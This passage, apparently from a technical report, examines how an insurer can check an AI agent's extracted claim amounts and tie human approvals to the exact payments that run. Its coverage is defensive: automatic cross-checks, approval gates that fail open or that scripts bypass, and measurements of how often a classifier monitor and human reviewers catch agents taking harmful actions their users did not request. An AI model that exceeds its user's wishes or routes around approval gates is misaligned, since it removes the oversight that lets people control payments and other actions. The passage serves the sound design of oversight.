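The proof by Nguyen and colleagues fails when the schema excludes the right answer, because the model then has no valid way to give it. The insurer's schema from the previous section, for example, allows only EUR, GBP and CHF as currencies. If a traveller claims 1,480 US dollars, the model has to choose one of those three, and the log will show a valid claim in, say, euros. The remedy is to add a value such as "other" or "unknown". A schema printed in *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (2026) includes "other" in its list of entity types, but it also requires at least two entities from every question, so a question that mentioned only one would push the model to invent a second.

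Numerical limits can also cause wrong values. The insurer's schema caps the amount at 5,000 euros. Suppose a traveller claims 6,200 euros and the decoding software enforces the cap digit by digit. After `620`, the mask would block another zero, and the model might end the number there. The output would then pass validation as a claim for 620 euros, with no sign of the error. A safer schema would accept any positive amount and leave ordinary code to refer large claims to a person.

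If the schema requires a booking reference and the letter contains none, the model still has to fill the field and may invent a reference. Lee and colleagues saw a case of this problem with GPT-5.4-nano when they enforced formats other than JSON. The model filled the answer field with text such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" and never did the calculation. Allowing null, as suggested earlier for missing amounts, lets the model mark the reference as missing. The insurer should track how often the model returns null, because it may also do so for a reference that is on the page.

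A field can influence only the fields written after it, which matters when the answer requires reasoning. In a small comparison, Ray found that models got 36.5% of answers right when the schema had a field for the rationale, but 26.8% when it had only an answer field. They did best, at 40.7%, when they solved the problem in free text and then put the answer into JSON. Lee and colleagues tested a similar two-step method, which significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened it in two, but roughly doubled the number of tokens. If the vendor uses two calls, the log needs to include the text passed between them, because the second call could copy a figure wrongly.

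### Checking the amount against other evidence

The harness has to compare the amount with something else to catch the model's error of writing 1840, which a better schema would not have prevented. Little published evidence seems to exist on how many errors the following checks catch, so an insurer would have to measure this on its own claims.

The simplest check is arithmetic between fields. Suppose the letter lists a hotel at 710 euros, a flight at 620 and a transfer at 150. If the schema includes these items as well as the total, ordinary code can add them up, get 1,480 and flag the 1,840. The code can also suggest swapped digits as the cause, because swapping two digits always changes a number by a multiple of nine, and the difference here is 360. Arithmetic catches an error in one field or a missing item. It misses a misread item if the model also writes a total to match, and it cannot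 check a letter with a single figure. It also flags letters in which the traveller added up wrongly, but someone ought to look at those anyway.

Next, the harness can look values up in the system of record, the database that the insurer treats as authoritative. It can confirm that the policy number exists, belongs to the person who wrote the letter and covers the dates of the trip. This catches invented or garbled policy numbers, which a schema accepts if they have the right form, but misses a real policy number that belongs to a different claim by the same traveller. The claimed amount appears only in the letter, so the harness can only check it indirectly, against the cost of the insured trip. A claim for 1,840 euros fails if the trip cost 1,600 euros but passes if it cost 2,500.

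The most direct way to check the amount is to compare the model's quotation with the letter. Code first searches the letter's text for the quotation, "I am claiming 1,480 euros", which catches invented quotations. It then compares the number in the quotation with the `amount` field, which catches the incorrect value 1840. The check misses a wrong amount if the model quotes the wrong passage, such as a sentence with an earlier estimate of 1,840 euros. It also misses one if the text-recognition software misread the scan, because the quotation would match the faulty text.

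Marking the exact place on the page where a value appears is harder for a system. *ExtractBench* (2026) reports that specialised extraction services had an F1 score of only 46.4% at locating the source of a value word by word. F1 combines the share of marked words that are correct with the share of correct words that are marked. The general-purpose models and coding agents in the test returned no source evidence unless asked. For a typed letter, searching the letter for the quoted text is simpler and probably more reliable.

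Policy rules in code catch proposals that the insurer forbids, regardless of which component caused the problem. The insurer might refuse payments to an account that the traveller has never used, or require receipts for amounts above 1,500 euros. The second rule would have stopped the 1,840 euro payment, but the same error on a smaller claim would have passed. A rule also needs a trustworthy value to test against. A rule against paying more than the traveller claimed would miss this error if the claimed amount came from the same model output, because the code would compare 1840 with 1840.

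### Why a second model repeats some errors

The last automatic check is to have another model extract the amount, with the claim going to a person if the two figures differ. This catches random slips, including those in letters with only one figure and no itemised list. It misses cases where both models make the same mistake, which several studies suggest are common.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that pairs of models often gave the same answer when both were wrong, and that more accurate models did so more often. Two models with no publicly known connection gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that chose a wrong option picked the same one 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. In *The Oracle's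 Fingerprint* (2026), the forecast errors of three older models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

These studies used multiple-choice questions and forecasts, so the rates may not apply to reading letters. There are far more ways to misread an amount than to answer a multiple-choice question wrongly, so two models are unlikely to produce the same wrong figure by chance. But both could read a smudged 4 as an 8, and if they receive the same faulty text, both will report the figure in it. The second model should therefore come from a different provider and read the original scan without access to the first model's answer.

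Disagreement among models can be a useful warning of an error even when a majority vote picks the wrong answer, because at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions about Colombian law.

An insurer can measure how much two models' errors overlap by testing both on letters whose amounts it already knows. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measures how often both models give the same wrong answer, as a share of the cases in which at least one is wrong. If the second model is used to check the first, the insurer also needs the share of the first model's errors that the second repeats, because comparing their answers will not catch those errors.

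### Five checks on 10,000 claims

Suppose the first model gets the amount wrong in 200 of 10,000 claims. Tested separately on these 200 errors, the arithmetic check stops 50%, the lookup 20%, the quotation check 70%, the policy rules 10% and the second model 80%. These figures are invented.

If the checks fail independently, the shares they miss can be multiplied:

`200 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.2 ≈ 4`

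Only about four wrong amounts would get through. Now suppose instead that 40 of the 200 errors come from bad scans, which defeat several checks at once. The overall catch rate of each check stays the same, but the errors it catches are mostly in clear letters:

| Check | Catch rate, 160 clear letters | Catch rate, 40 bad scans | Errors left if independent | Errors left if correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
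| Arithmetic | 60% | 10% | 100 | 100 |
| Lookup | 20% | 20% | 80 | 80 |
| Quotation | 85% | 10% | 24 | 34 |
| Policy rules | 10% | 10% | 22 | 30 |
| Second model | 95% | 20% | 4 | 19 |

About 19 wrong amounts now get through, more than four times as many, and nearly all of them come from bad scans. The second model still catches 80% of all 200 errors when tested alone, but only 37% of those that reach it, because the earlier checks have removed most of the easy ones. Measuring this requires the harness to run every check on every claim and log every result. If it stops at the first failure, nobody can tell which errors the later checks would also have caught.

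Adding a third model with the same catch rates as the second would reduce the 19 errors only to about 15. A check that doesn't depend on the scan would catch many more. If the traveller also typed the amount into a web form, and comparing the two figures caught 90% of errors in both groups, about two of the 19 would remain.

More checks also mean more false alarms. If each of the five checks wrongly flagged 1% of the 9,800 correct claims, independently of the others, about 480 correct claims would go to a person along with the 181 wrong ones.

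## Tying a human approval to the exact action that runs

In the last example, the five checks would send about 660 of 10,000 claims to a human handler. The insurer will later cite the handler's approval as evidence, so it has to know what effect the approval had in the software. Engineers can test whether a review gate correctly applies the handler's decision without knowing how carefully the handler reads.

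### The states of a gate

The harness turns the model's output into a proposed payment, holds it and shows it to the handler, who approves, changes or rejects it. The payment system then executes an approved payment, unless the approval has expired. The approval means something only if a condition holds at each state:

| State | What must be true | What could otherwise happen to the travel claim |
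|---|---|---|
| Proposed | The proposal has its own identifier and fixed values | The harness updates the amount while the handler is reading |
| Held | No program can send the payment without an approval | A nightly batch job pays every open claim |
| Shown | The screen takes its values from the held proposal | The handler reads 1,480 in a summary and approves 1,840 |
| Approved | The approval names the values as well as the claim | Nobody can tell which sum the handler accepted |
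| Changed | The new values form a new proposal, which needs its own approval | The harness revises the amount after the click and pays under the old approval |
| Rejected | The refusal blocks every route to the payment | The harness offers the same payment to a second handler, who knows nothing of the refusal |
| Executed | The component that pays checks the approval and accepts it once | A retry pays the traveller twice |
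| Expired | An unanswered proposal or an old approval permits nothing | The harness pays in June on an approval from March |

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) distinguishes an advisory review from an effective gate. With an advisory review, the action can still run after the software logs a rejection. An effective gate passes the decision to a component that controls execution, so a rejection changes what the software can do next. The two look alike on a workflow diagram, and their logs may also look alike until a reviewer rejects an action.

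Jarmak's own approval queue was not an effective gate. When components were missing, scripts could bypass the wait for human approval. The system also built its commands without validating them, which weakened the connection between the proposal under review and the command that ran. In another of Jarmak's systems, a hook was supposed to block code changes until there was a reproducible failure, but it stopped enforcing this when a program it needed was missing. Engineers call this failing open. A payment gate should fail closed, so that payments wait if the authorisation server is down. Some payments cannot wait, and Jarmak recommends that any emergency bypass leave a record of who was responsible, the reason, the scope of the exception, the evidence available at the time and the follow-up required.

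Jarmak would test a gate by running it in a contained environment and removing each component it depends on in turn. Testers would also approve, reject, change and cancel proposals, let some time out, present stale approvals and try other routes to the same action. The insurer would need to check whether the test payment system sent an order, because the gate's log may show a rejection even if it did.

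Jarmak grades the research support for human gates as thin. That matters less for these tests than it would for a claim about people, because the insurer can run them on its own system. Checking a settings file cannot replace the tests. In one of Zhao's constructed examples, an agent's configuration includes an approval step, but Zhao points out that a configuration doesn't record which emails went out.

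### What a bound approval contains

A payment system that relied on the single log line from the start of the case would have no amount to check. The access token from the delegation example has the same gap. A bound approval names the values that determine the effect:

```json
{
  "approval_id": "ap-90213",
  "correlation_id": "claim-7731-a",
  "approver": "handler-0412",
  "action": "pay_claim",
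  "amount": "1840.00",
  "currency": "EUR",
  "payee_account": "...4417",
  "approved_at": "2026-03-11T09:20:05Z",
  "expires_at": "2026-03-11T09:30:05Z",
  "max_uses": 1
}
```

The component that carries out the action, here the insurer's payment system, has to compare these values with the order it receives. If the vendor's harness made the comparison, the insurer would have to trust the vendor again, and the action that runs could differ from the one the person approved.

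| Situation | Unbound approval | Bound approval |
|---|---|---|
| The handler approves 1,840 and the harness orders 1,840 | Payment goes out | Payment goes out, and the record contains the approved sum |
| The handler corrects the amount to 1,480, but a bug leaves 1,840 in the order | Payment goes out | Payment system refuses |
| The harness sends the same order twice | Traveller receives the money twice | Second order has no effect |
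| The order arrives three weeks late | Payment goes out | Payment system refuses |

In the actual dispute, binding the approval to the exact payment would not have prevented the loss of 360 euros, because the handler approved 1,840 euros and the payment system paid that amount. It would have settled one part of the argument, because the handler could not have claimed to have approved "the claim" at whatever sum the letter stated.

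Single-use approvals have to account for failed connections. If the harness sends an order and gets no reply, it cannot determine whether the payment went through. When it repeats the order under the same approval, the payment system should return the original result without paying again.

The insurer also has to choose which values in the request to bind the approval to. Binding all of them, including the time of sending, would mean that a retry one second later needed a new approval, while binding too few would permit actions that nobody considered. Zhao's sample policy for emails binds the recipient and the attachment but not the message text, so one approval would cover any text sent to that recipient with that file.

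### A challenge from the payment system

Rosomakho, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *OAuth Transaction Authorization Challenge*, propose a standard way to obtain bound approvals. For the travel claim, it would work as follows:

1. The agent asks the insurer's payment system to pay 1,840 euros.
2. The payment system answers with a challenge, a signed message that contains the amount, the payee, an expiry time and a unique transaction identifier.
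3. The agent passes the challenge on unchanged to a client program, which checks the signature and presents it to the authorisation server.
4. The server determines who has to approve the payment and asks that person.
5. If the person approves, the server issues an access token that describes the approved payment and contains the same identifier.
6. The agent repeats its request with the token, and the payment system checks that the token covers the payment before it pays.

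The payment system, not the agent, writes the description of the payment. The client must base the display on the signed challenge and treat anything the agent adds as advisory. Asking for the handler's passkey again for a large payment is a different safeguard, which gives better evidence of who is at the computer but not of what they approved.

In an example from an individual Internet-Draft dated June 2026, the challenge for approving a payment of 5,000 pounds expires after 300 seconds. That would suit a customer holding a phone, but an insurer whose handlers work through a queue might need it to last several hours.

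After the payment system accepts the access token, its internal components may still pass the order among themselves. Kasselman and colleagues recommend exchanging the access token at that point for a short-lived transaction token. This token is tied to one transaction, and nobody can reuse it with a different amount.

A longer expiry leaves more time for circumstances to change. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) gives the example of two agents that share a $100,000 budget. One may spend $45,000 and the other $60,000. Each purchase fits the budget, but if each agent sees only its own, they can spend $105,000 between them. The same could happen under a travel policy with a 3,000-euro limit if one handler approved 1,840 euros for the trip and a colleague approved 1,300 for medical costs, even though both approvals were correctly bound and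 in date.

In Sterling's design, agents can only propose changes. A single component with a view of the whole system checks each proposal against fixed rules, and only that component can carry it out. It writes one log entry per decision and, when it refuses a proposal, records the rule that the proposal would have broken. Sterling proves that the rules hold whatever the agents propose, but the proof does not cover badly written rules, and a person with authority over the system can still override the rules. The insurer can apply this design by having the payment system check the policy's remaining cover at the moment of payment, even if the gate checked it earlier.

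### Confirmations and grants

With most gates, a person responds to the approval request inside the agent's own interface, and the harness then logs the answer. Two emails from Zhao's constructed case show why it matters where approval happens. Under the firm's policy, before the agent sends an attachment outside the firm, a signed-in person must approve a grant that specifies the recipient and the attachment's hash.

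| | Email tx-19 | Email tx-23 |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 4 March 2026 | 6 March 2026 |
| Agent's log | Recipient, attachment hash and a reference to grant g-5531 | Recipient, attachment hash and a confirmation by the user alvarez in the chat interface |
| Authorisation server's log | At 10:02:11, alvarez approved g-5531 for the same recipient and hash | No grant that covers the email |
| Mail gateway's log | Delivery at 10:02:15 with a matching hash | Delivery with a matching hash |
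| Verdict | Meets the policy | Violates the policy, if the server's log is complete |

Both entries in the agent's log name the same user, so a hurried auditor might miss the difference between them. The entry for tx-19 points to a record that the agent did not write, which the auditor can look up. For tx-23, the only evidence of approval is a line written by the same software that was trying to send the email. That line establishes that the interface logged a confirmation under alvarez's account. Alvarez may well have clicked and meant it, and Zhao notes that the verdict does not show a lack of intent.

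Zhao proves that such confirmations cannot support a claim that a person approved every action. As with missing log entries, an auditor with only the agent's records would see the same records whether or not anyone had approved the email. The proof also applies when an independent record of the approval exists but omits a value the policy requires, such as the recipient.

In the travel case, the vendor's harness logged the handler's click, so the insurer has the same kind of confirmation as in tx-23. The remedy is for the insurer's authorisation server to record the approval and for the payment system to refuse any order without a matching grant. Zhao recommends the equivalent for emails. If the gateway had checked for a grant before delivery, it would have stopped tx-23, and the auditor would have found a blocked email instead of a violation.

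Kasselman and colleagues likewise require that a confirmation in an agent's interface be tied to a grant from the authorisation server. They suggest using an existing protocol that sends the user a request outside the agent, such as a phone notification, but acknowledge that mid-task approvals may need further design work. IDPro's *Assembly Required*, an article about their draft, reports that this gap has already led to another draft, probably the proposal by Rosomakho and colleagues, who include three of the AIMS authors.

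### One call, a plan or a batch

Approval gates are common in deployed products. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) reviewed 21 agent systems as of April 2026 and found that 15 pause while running to ask a person to approve actions. The review relied on public documentation, and many of the systems are programming tools. It does not show how many of the 15 would pass the tests described above.

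The products differ in how much one approval covers:

| Unit of approval | Example | What the approver knows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call | Default in Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code | The exact arguments, if the screen displays them | One task can produce dozens of requests |
| A plan | Devin, another programming agent | The intended steps | Many arguments do not exist yet |
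| A scoped batch | Zhao's policy for emails | Every item and its recipient | A long list is easy to skim |
| A session or "always allow" | GitHub's Copilot CLI | The type of action | Covers actions nobody has seen |

Approving a plan works poorly for payments. When the agent proposes to read the letter, check the policy and pay the claim, the model has not yet extracted an amount, so the approval cannot include one. The handler could set a ceiling, but a ceiling of 2,000 euros would have allowed the payment of 1,840 euros. Devin adds a second approval at the end, when a person reviews the finished code, and a claims agent would need a similar approval just before payment.

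Zhao prefers the scoped batch, arguing that approving every action separately may encourage people to accept without checking. Under the sample policy, one grant can list several documents for one recipient, and an auditor can still match each email to the grant. The insurer could likewise ask a handler to approve 20 listed payments at once, each with its amount and account, and the payment system would accept only those 20 orders. An approval that said only "Pay today's claims" would take as few clicks, but the payment system would have no list to check the orders against.

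Wang and colleagues find that the most common production interface lets users allow or deny an action and have the software remember the choice. Each "always allow" widens what the agent may do, and few products offer a way to narrow it again. A safer way to reduce interruptions is a sandbox, a closed environment in which the agent can act freely. Wang and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that sandboxing cut Claude Code's permission requests by 84%. It would help less with claims, because a payment takes effect outside any sandbox.

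LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, also lets the approver edit an action's values. This is the most useful option for the insurer, because a handler who notices the error can enter 1,480 instead of rejecting the claim and waiting for another attempt. The log then has to include both the proposed value and the edited one.

### Which actions deserve a gate

Requiring human approval is worth the delay when an action is hard to undo, has effects outside the organisation or involves a lot of money. Rosomakho and colleagues list payments, publishing, deleting data, changing access rights and disclosing sensitive information. For the insurer, the equivalents would be paying claims, changing a traveller's bank account, emailing outsiders and deleting letters. Looking up a policy or drafting a reply can go ahead without approval.

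Exempting small payments from approval is reasonable, but the limit should apply to totals as well. If the insurer exempted payments of up to 50 euros and a faulty update caused the model to propose 50 euros on each of 10,000 claims, the insurer would pay out 500,000 euros without anyone approving it. Holding only the claims that automatic checks flag would also let errors through. In the earlier example, about 19 wrong amounts passed all five checks, so no handler would see those payments.

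Some operators exempt an agent from approval based on its record. Jarmak cites a practitioner's protocol in which a type of action can become automatic once reviewers approve about 95% of proposals unchanged, while irreversible actions always need approval. No measurements support the 95% threshold, and it would be a poor guide for the insurer. If the model gets 2% of amounts wrong, a perfect reviewer approves 98% of proposals unchanged and a reviewer who approves without reading reaches 100%, so both exceed the threshold.

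Estimating the risk of each action may work better. Wang and colleagues highlight RTBAS, a research system that asks for approval only when an action is risky. It prevented every targeted attack in controlled experiments and reduced the agent's usefulness by 2%. None of the 21 products had adopted it. Attacks on an agent are also a different problem from misread figures.

### Separation of duties

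Organisations that handle money commonly have one person prepare a payment and another approve it, so that one employee cannot move funds alone, by mistake or by theft. Zhao notes that this approval has its own independent record, whereas an AI agent often records the approvals of its own actions.

The travel claim satisfies the rule if the handler approves the proposal unchanged, because the model proposes, the handler approves and the payment system pays. If the handler types in a new amount or bank account, the same person has written and approved the payment. The insurer could accept this for reductions, such as 1,840 to 1,480, and require a second person to approve increases and any change of account.

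The design by Rosomakho and colleagues can support this, because the authorisation server chooses the approver, who need not be the person the agent works for. For example, the server could send a change of bank account to a supervisor for approval. But their definition of an approving party also includes a "policy authority", which may be software. A valid token therefore does not prove that a human approved the action, so the grant log has to record whether the approver was a person or software.

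Separation of duties also has to cover the approval gate. The agent's credentials should not let it give approvals, and a second agent from the same vendor does not count as a second person. Anyone who can raise the exemption limit or change the list of approvers can in effect approve payments in advance, so the insurer should give that power to someone who does not handle claims, and should log each change along with the limit it replaced.

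## How often human reviewers catch a wrong output

An approval step can pass every engineering test even if the reviewer approves everything. To estimate whether a handler would notice that 1,840 is wrong, the insurer needs the catch rate, which is the share of wrong proposals that a reviewer stops. An approval log isn't enough to calculate this rate, because someone also has to know which proposals were wrong. Most of the useful evidence comes from software development and medicine, where researchers have planted errors or followed cases until the correct answer was known.

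### One dangerous command in a coding session

The most direct measurement concerns Claude Code, which used to ask its user before running most commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid professional testers worked on code in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a dangerous command in place of its original text. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode, which uses a language model to classify each action, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

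Anthropic adds that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers refused six that the classifier allowed. The remaining figures follow by subtraction:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If each command had needed approval from both the testers and the classifier, 943 commands, or 89.6%, would have been stopped, about half a percentage point more than with the classifier alone. The testers refused 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it missed, so the testers' errors overlapped with the classifier's, as the errors of the five automatic checks did in the claims example.

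The testers had little reason to be careful, because they were not working on their own projects and approving the command did no damage. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. A developer whose own database was at risk might read more closely, although months of harmless prompts could make that developer less careful.

Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells Claude Code and published the figures to justify making auto mode the default. The post doesn't report how often the testers or the classifier refused harmless commands in the experiment, which matters because refusing every command would also produce a perfect catch rate.

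In an earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic reports that the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff and missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as having the user's consent. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who checks every action carefully, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

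The classifier would be little help with the traveller's claim. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but Anthropic removes file contents and other tool results so that hidden instructions in them cannot influence it. A similar classifier at the insurer would receive the order for 1,840 euros without the letter, so it would have no basis for flagging the order.

The testers' catch rate also fell over a session, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This looks like habituation, in which people respond less to something they have seen many times. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the rates compare different people. Those who got that far may have been quicker and less careful from the start.

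In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents. Anthropic takes the high approval rate as a sign that many users click without reading, but it is weak evidence on its own, since most commands are harmless and deserve approval. The higher rejection rate for plans does suggest that people engage more with some requests than with others. However, it doesn't measure how often they catch wrong outputs, because a developer may reject a sound plan in favour of another approach.

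Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, using a model to grade the harm. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so differences in the users or their work could account for part of the gap.

### Habituation and workload in code review

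Software teams usually review each other's work through pull requests, which are proposed changes that wait for approval before they enter a project. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people on GitHub who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents. They put each person's reviews in order, 11,429 in all, and compared the earliest tenth with the latest:

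| | Earliest tenth | Latest tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

The approval rate rose less between the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews, from 30.1% to 36.8%. The rate rose for 52% of reviewers and fell for 28%.

Yu and colleagues consider habituation the most likely explanation. They argue that reviewers with good reason to trust an agent would approve more of its work but inspect it just as closely. These reviewers instead wrote 22% fewer comments on the code. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general. The typical size of the agents' changes also stayed about the same.

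Better code could explain most of this too. All four of the main agents received updates during the seven months. If their code improved while human code did not, careful reviewers would approve more of the agents' work and comment on it less. Yu and colleagues found that a reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the calendar date did, which is evidence against a general improvement in the agents' code. But reviewers gain experience as time passes, so the two effects are hard to separate for someone with 17 reviews, the median. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no measure of code quality, so nobody can calculate from their data how many faults the reviewers caught early or late.

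*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling each engineer's output with AI. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled.

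| Share of pull requests with | Before the increase | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |
| A human review with a written comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | About 50% | About 50% |

The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while approvals without comments roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fixed amount of attention and handled the extra pull requests by approving them without comment.

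The share of changes that the company later reversed did not rise, and He and colleagues did not find an unusual number of bug fixes after AI-written changes. This is some evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but these measures miss undiscovered faults. A person who approves without comment may also still have read the code. The company had handed much of the reviewing to software, so its results cannot show how well people would have reviewed the changes alone.

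Automated review does not necessarily ease the load on human reviewers. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), based on a survey and on interviews with 24 developers who have heavy review loads, reports that developers found AI review useful for quality and speed. But those who used it did not have less difficulty keeping up.

Reviewers may also review some contributors' work less often. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source projects from 224 organisations that work on AI. Pull requests with traces of AI were less likely to receive a human review, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific contributors accounted for it.

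### Wrong suggestions in mammography

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues measured it in 27 radiologists, who rated how suspicious each of 50 mammograms looked. A supposed AI system suggested a rating for each image. Its suggestions were right for the first ten images, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

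| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings, right suggestion | Correct ratings, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The system was a simulation, and no patient's treatment depended on the answers. The gap between the columns also includes both the help from right suggestions and the harm from wrong ones, so it overstates how much worse the radiologists did with wrong suggestions than they would have done alone.

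A more recent experiment, *Automation bias in action* by Taib, Partridge and colleagues, included that comparison. It tested ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service with a median of 14 years' experience. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports the full results, which were published in July 2026. The readers interpreted 60 cases without help, then again at least six weeks later with a commercial AI tool that marked suspicious areas. In cases where the tool missed a cancer, the median share of cancers that readers detected fell from 71% without the tool to 39% with it.

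When the tool wrongly marked healthy breasts, however, the readers' specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, rose from 21% to 39%. Experienced readers may find it easier to dismiss a mark they can inspect than to search an area the tool has left unmarked. The sample was small, and the tool was wrong in 28 of the 60 cases, far more often than in real screening.

A missing warning could have a similar effect at the insurer. A handler used to seeing doubtful claims highlighted might check a claim without a highlight less carefully, even if its amount is one of the 19 wrong ones that pass all five checks.

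### Better results in the MASAI trial

Radiologists and AI did well together in MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to breast screening with or without AI support. In standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* explains that the software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. The arrangement reduced their reading work by 44%.

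*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results. An interval cancer is one diagnosed after a normal screening result, before the next screening round or within two years.

| | With AI | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
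| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, but the confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial therefore showed that AI support was not meaningfully worse on this measure, without proving that it was better. Screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, according to Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis. Most of the gain in sensitivity comes from these extra detections:

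`6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55) ≈ 80.5%`, compared with `5.0 / (5.0 + 1.76) ≈ 74%`

If some of the extra cancers would never have made anyone ill, the gain overstates the benefit. The trial did not measure this overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

MASAI differed from the experiments with wrong suggestions in several ways. It used a real tool in routine screening, where the tool's errors were presumably much rarer. The radiologists could check a mark by looking at the image around it. The software also determined how many people read each image, so the riskiest cases got more attention. Sánchez hypothesizes that AI helps most when the task is narrow and the output is easy to check.

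The MASAI trial's good results are compatible with a low catch rate. Suppose an insurer's handler working alone would get 3% of payment amounts wrong, while a model gets 2% wrong and the handler corrects a quarter of the model's errors. Then 1.5% of the final amounts would be wrong, fewer than either would get wrong alone, even though the handler missed three out of four of the model's errors. MASAI measured the overall outcome, but an insurer that cites a handler's approval as evidence that someone checked the payment is relying on the catch rate.

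### Meta-analyses of people working with AI

In 2024, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published a meta-analysis of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. According to a summary in *Confirmation bias* (2025), the losses occurred in decision tasks, while teams gained in content-creation tasks. Adding people usually made the results worse when the AI was better than they were, but the team usually outperformed both when the people were better.

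The meta-analysis found no overall loss or gain in the experiments from 2022 and 2023 alone, a possible sign that the problem was fading. Its successor, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), gives little support for that. It combined 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which had been in the earlier analysis.

| Comparison | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI, against people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
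| People with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The units are standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, −0.35 means a typical team would outscore only about 36% of results from the stronger partner alone.

This is compatible with MASAI, which compared radiologists using AI with radiologists working without it and had no group in which AI worked alone. Few experiments tested the AI by itself, so the −0.35 is based on only 171 results, and these varied widely. AI agents also selected the papers and extracted the numbers. Vaccaro and colleagues checked samples of 30 papers at each stage themselves and acknowledge that larger independent audits are necessary.

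They found better results where people and AI divided the work, for instance by handling different parts of a task. This is only an association, but it does not support having the model do all the reading while the handler only approves.

### Conditions that affect the catch rate

Reviewers caught about 5% to 45% of the planted errors in the command and mammogram-rating experiments, so no single published rate would suit the insurer. Several conditions recur across the studies, but few researchers have varied them one at a time.

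Rare errors are probably harder to catch. Jeremy Wolfe, a Harvard researcher quoted in Diagnostic Imaging (2025), notes that readers of medical images miss a larger share of disease as it becomes less common. Laboratory studies with many wrong suggestions may therefore overestimate how often reviewers catch errors in everyday work. In the example of 10,000 claims, about 27% of the claims flagged by the five checks have a wrong amount, compared with about 0.2% (one in 490) of the claims that pass. A handler who also reviewed the claims that pass would spend most days approving correct amounts.

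The number of requests also matters. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that an agent's user has to supervise it while trying to finish a task of their own, and each request interrupts that task. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews and a survey, reports that how closely software practitioners monitor agents depends on fatigue and time, as well as on risk and trust.

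Reviewers also need information that does not come from the model. In a trial Sánchez describes, doctors working on difficult cases had a median score of 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, although the model alone scored 92%. The doctors may have been unable to tell when its advice was right, since checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. The claims handler's task is easier because comparing two figures takes seconds if the letter is on the screen.

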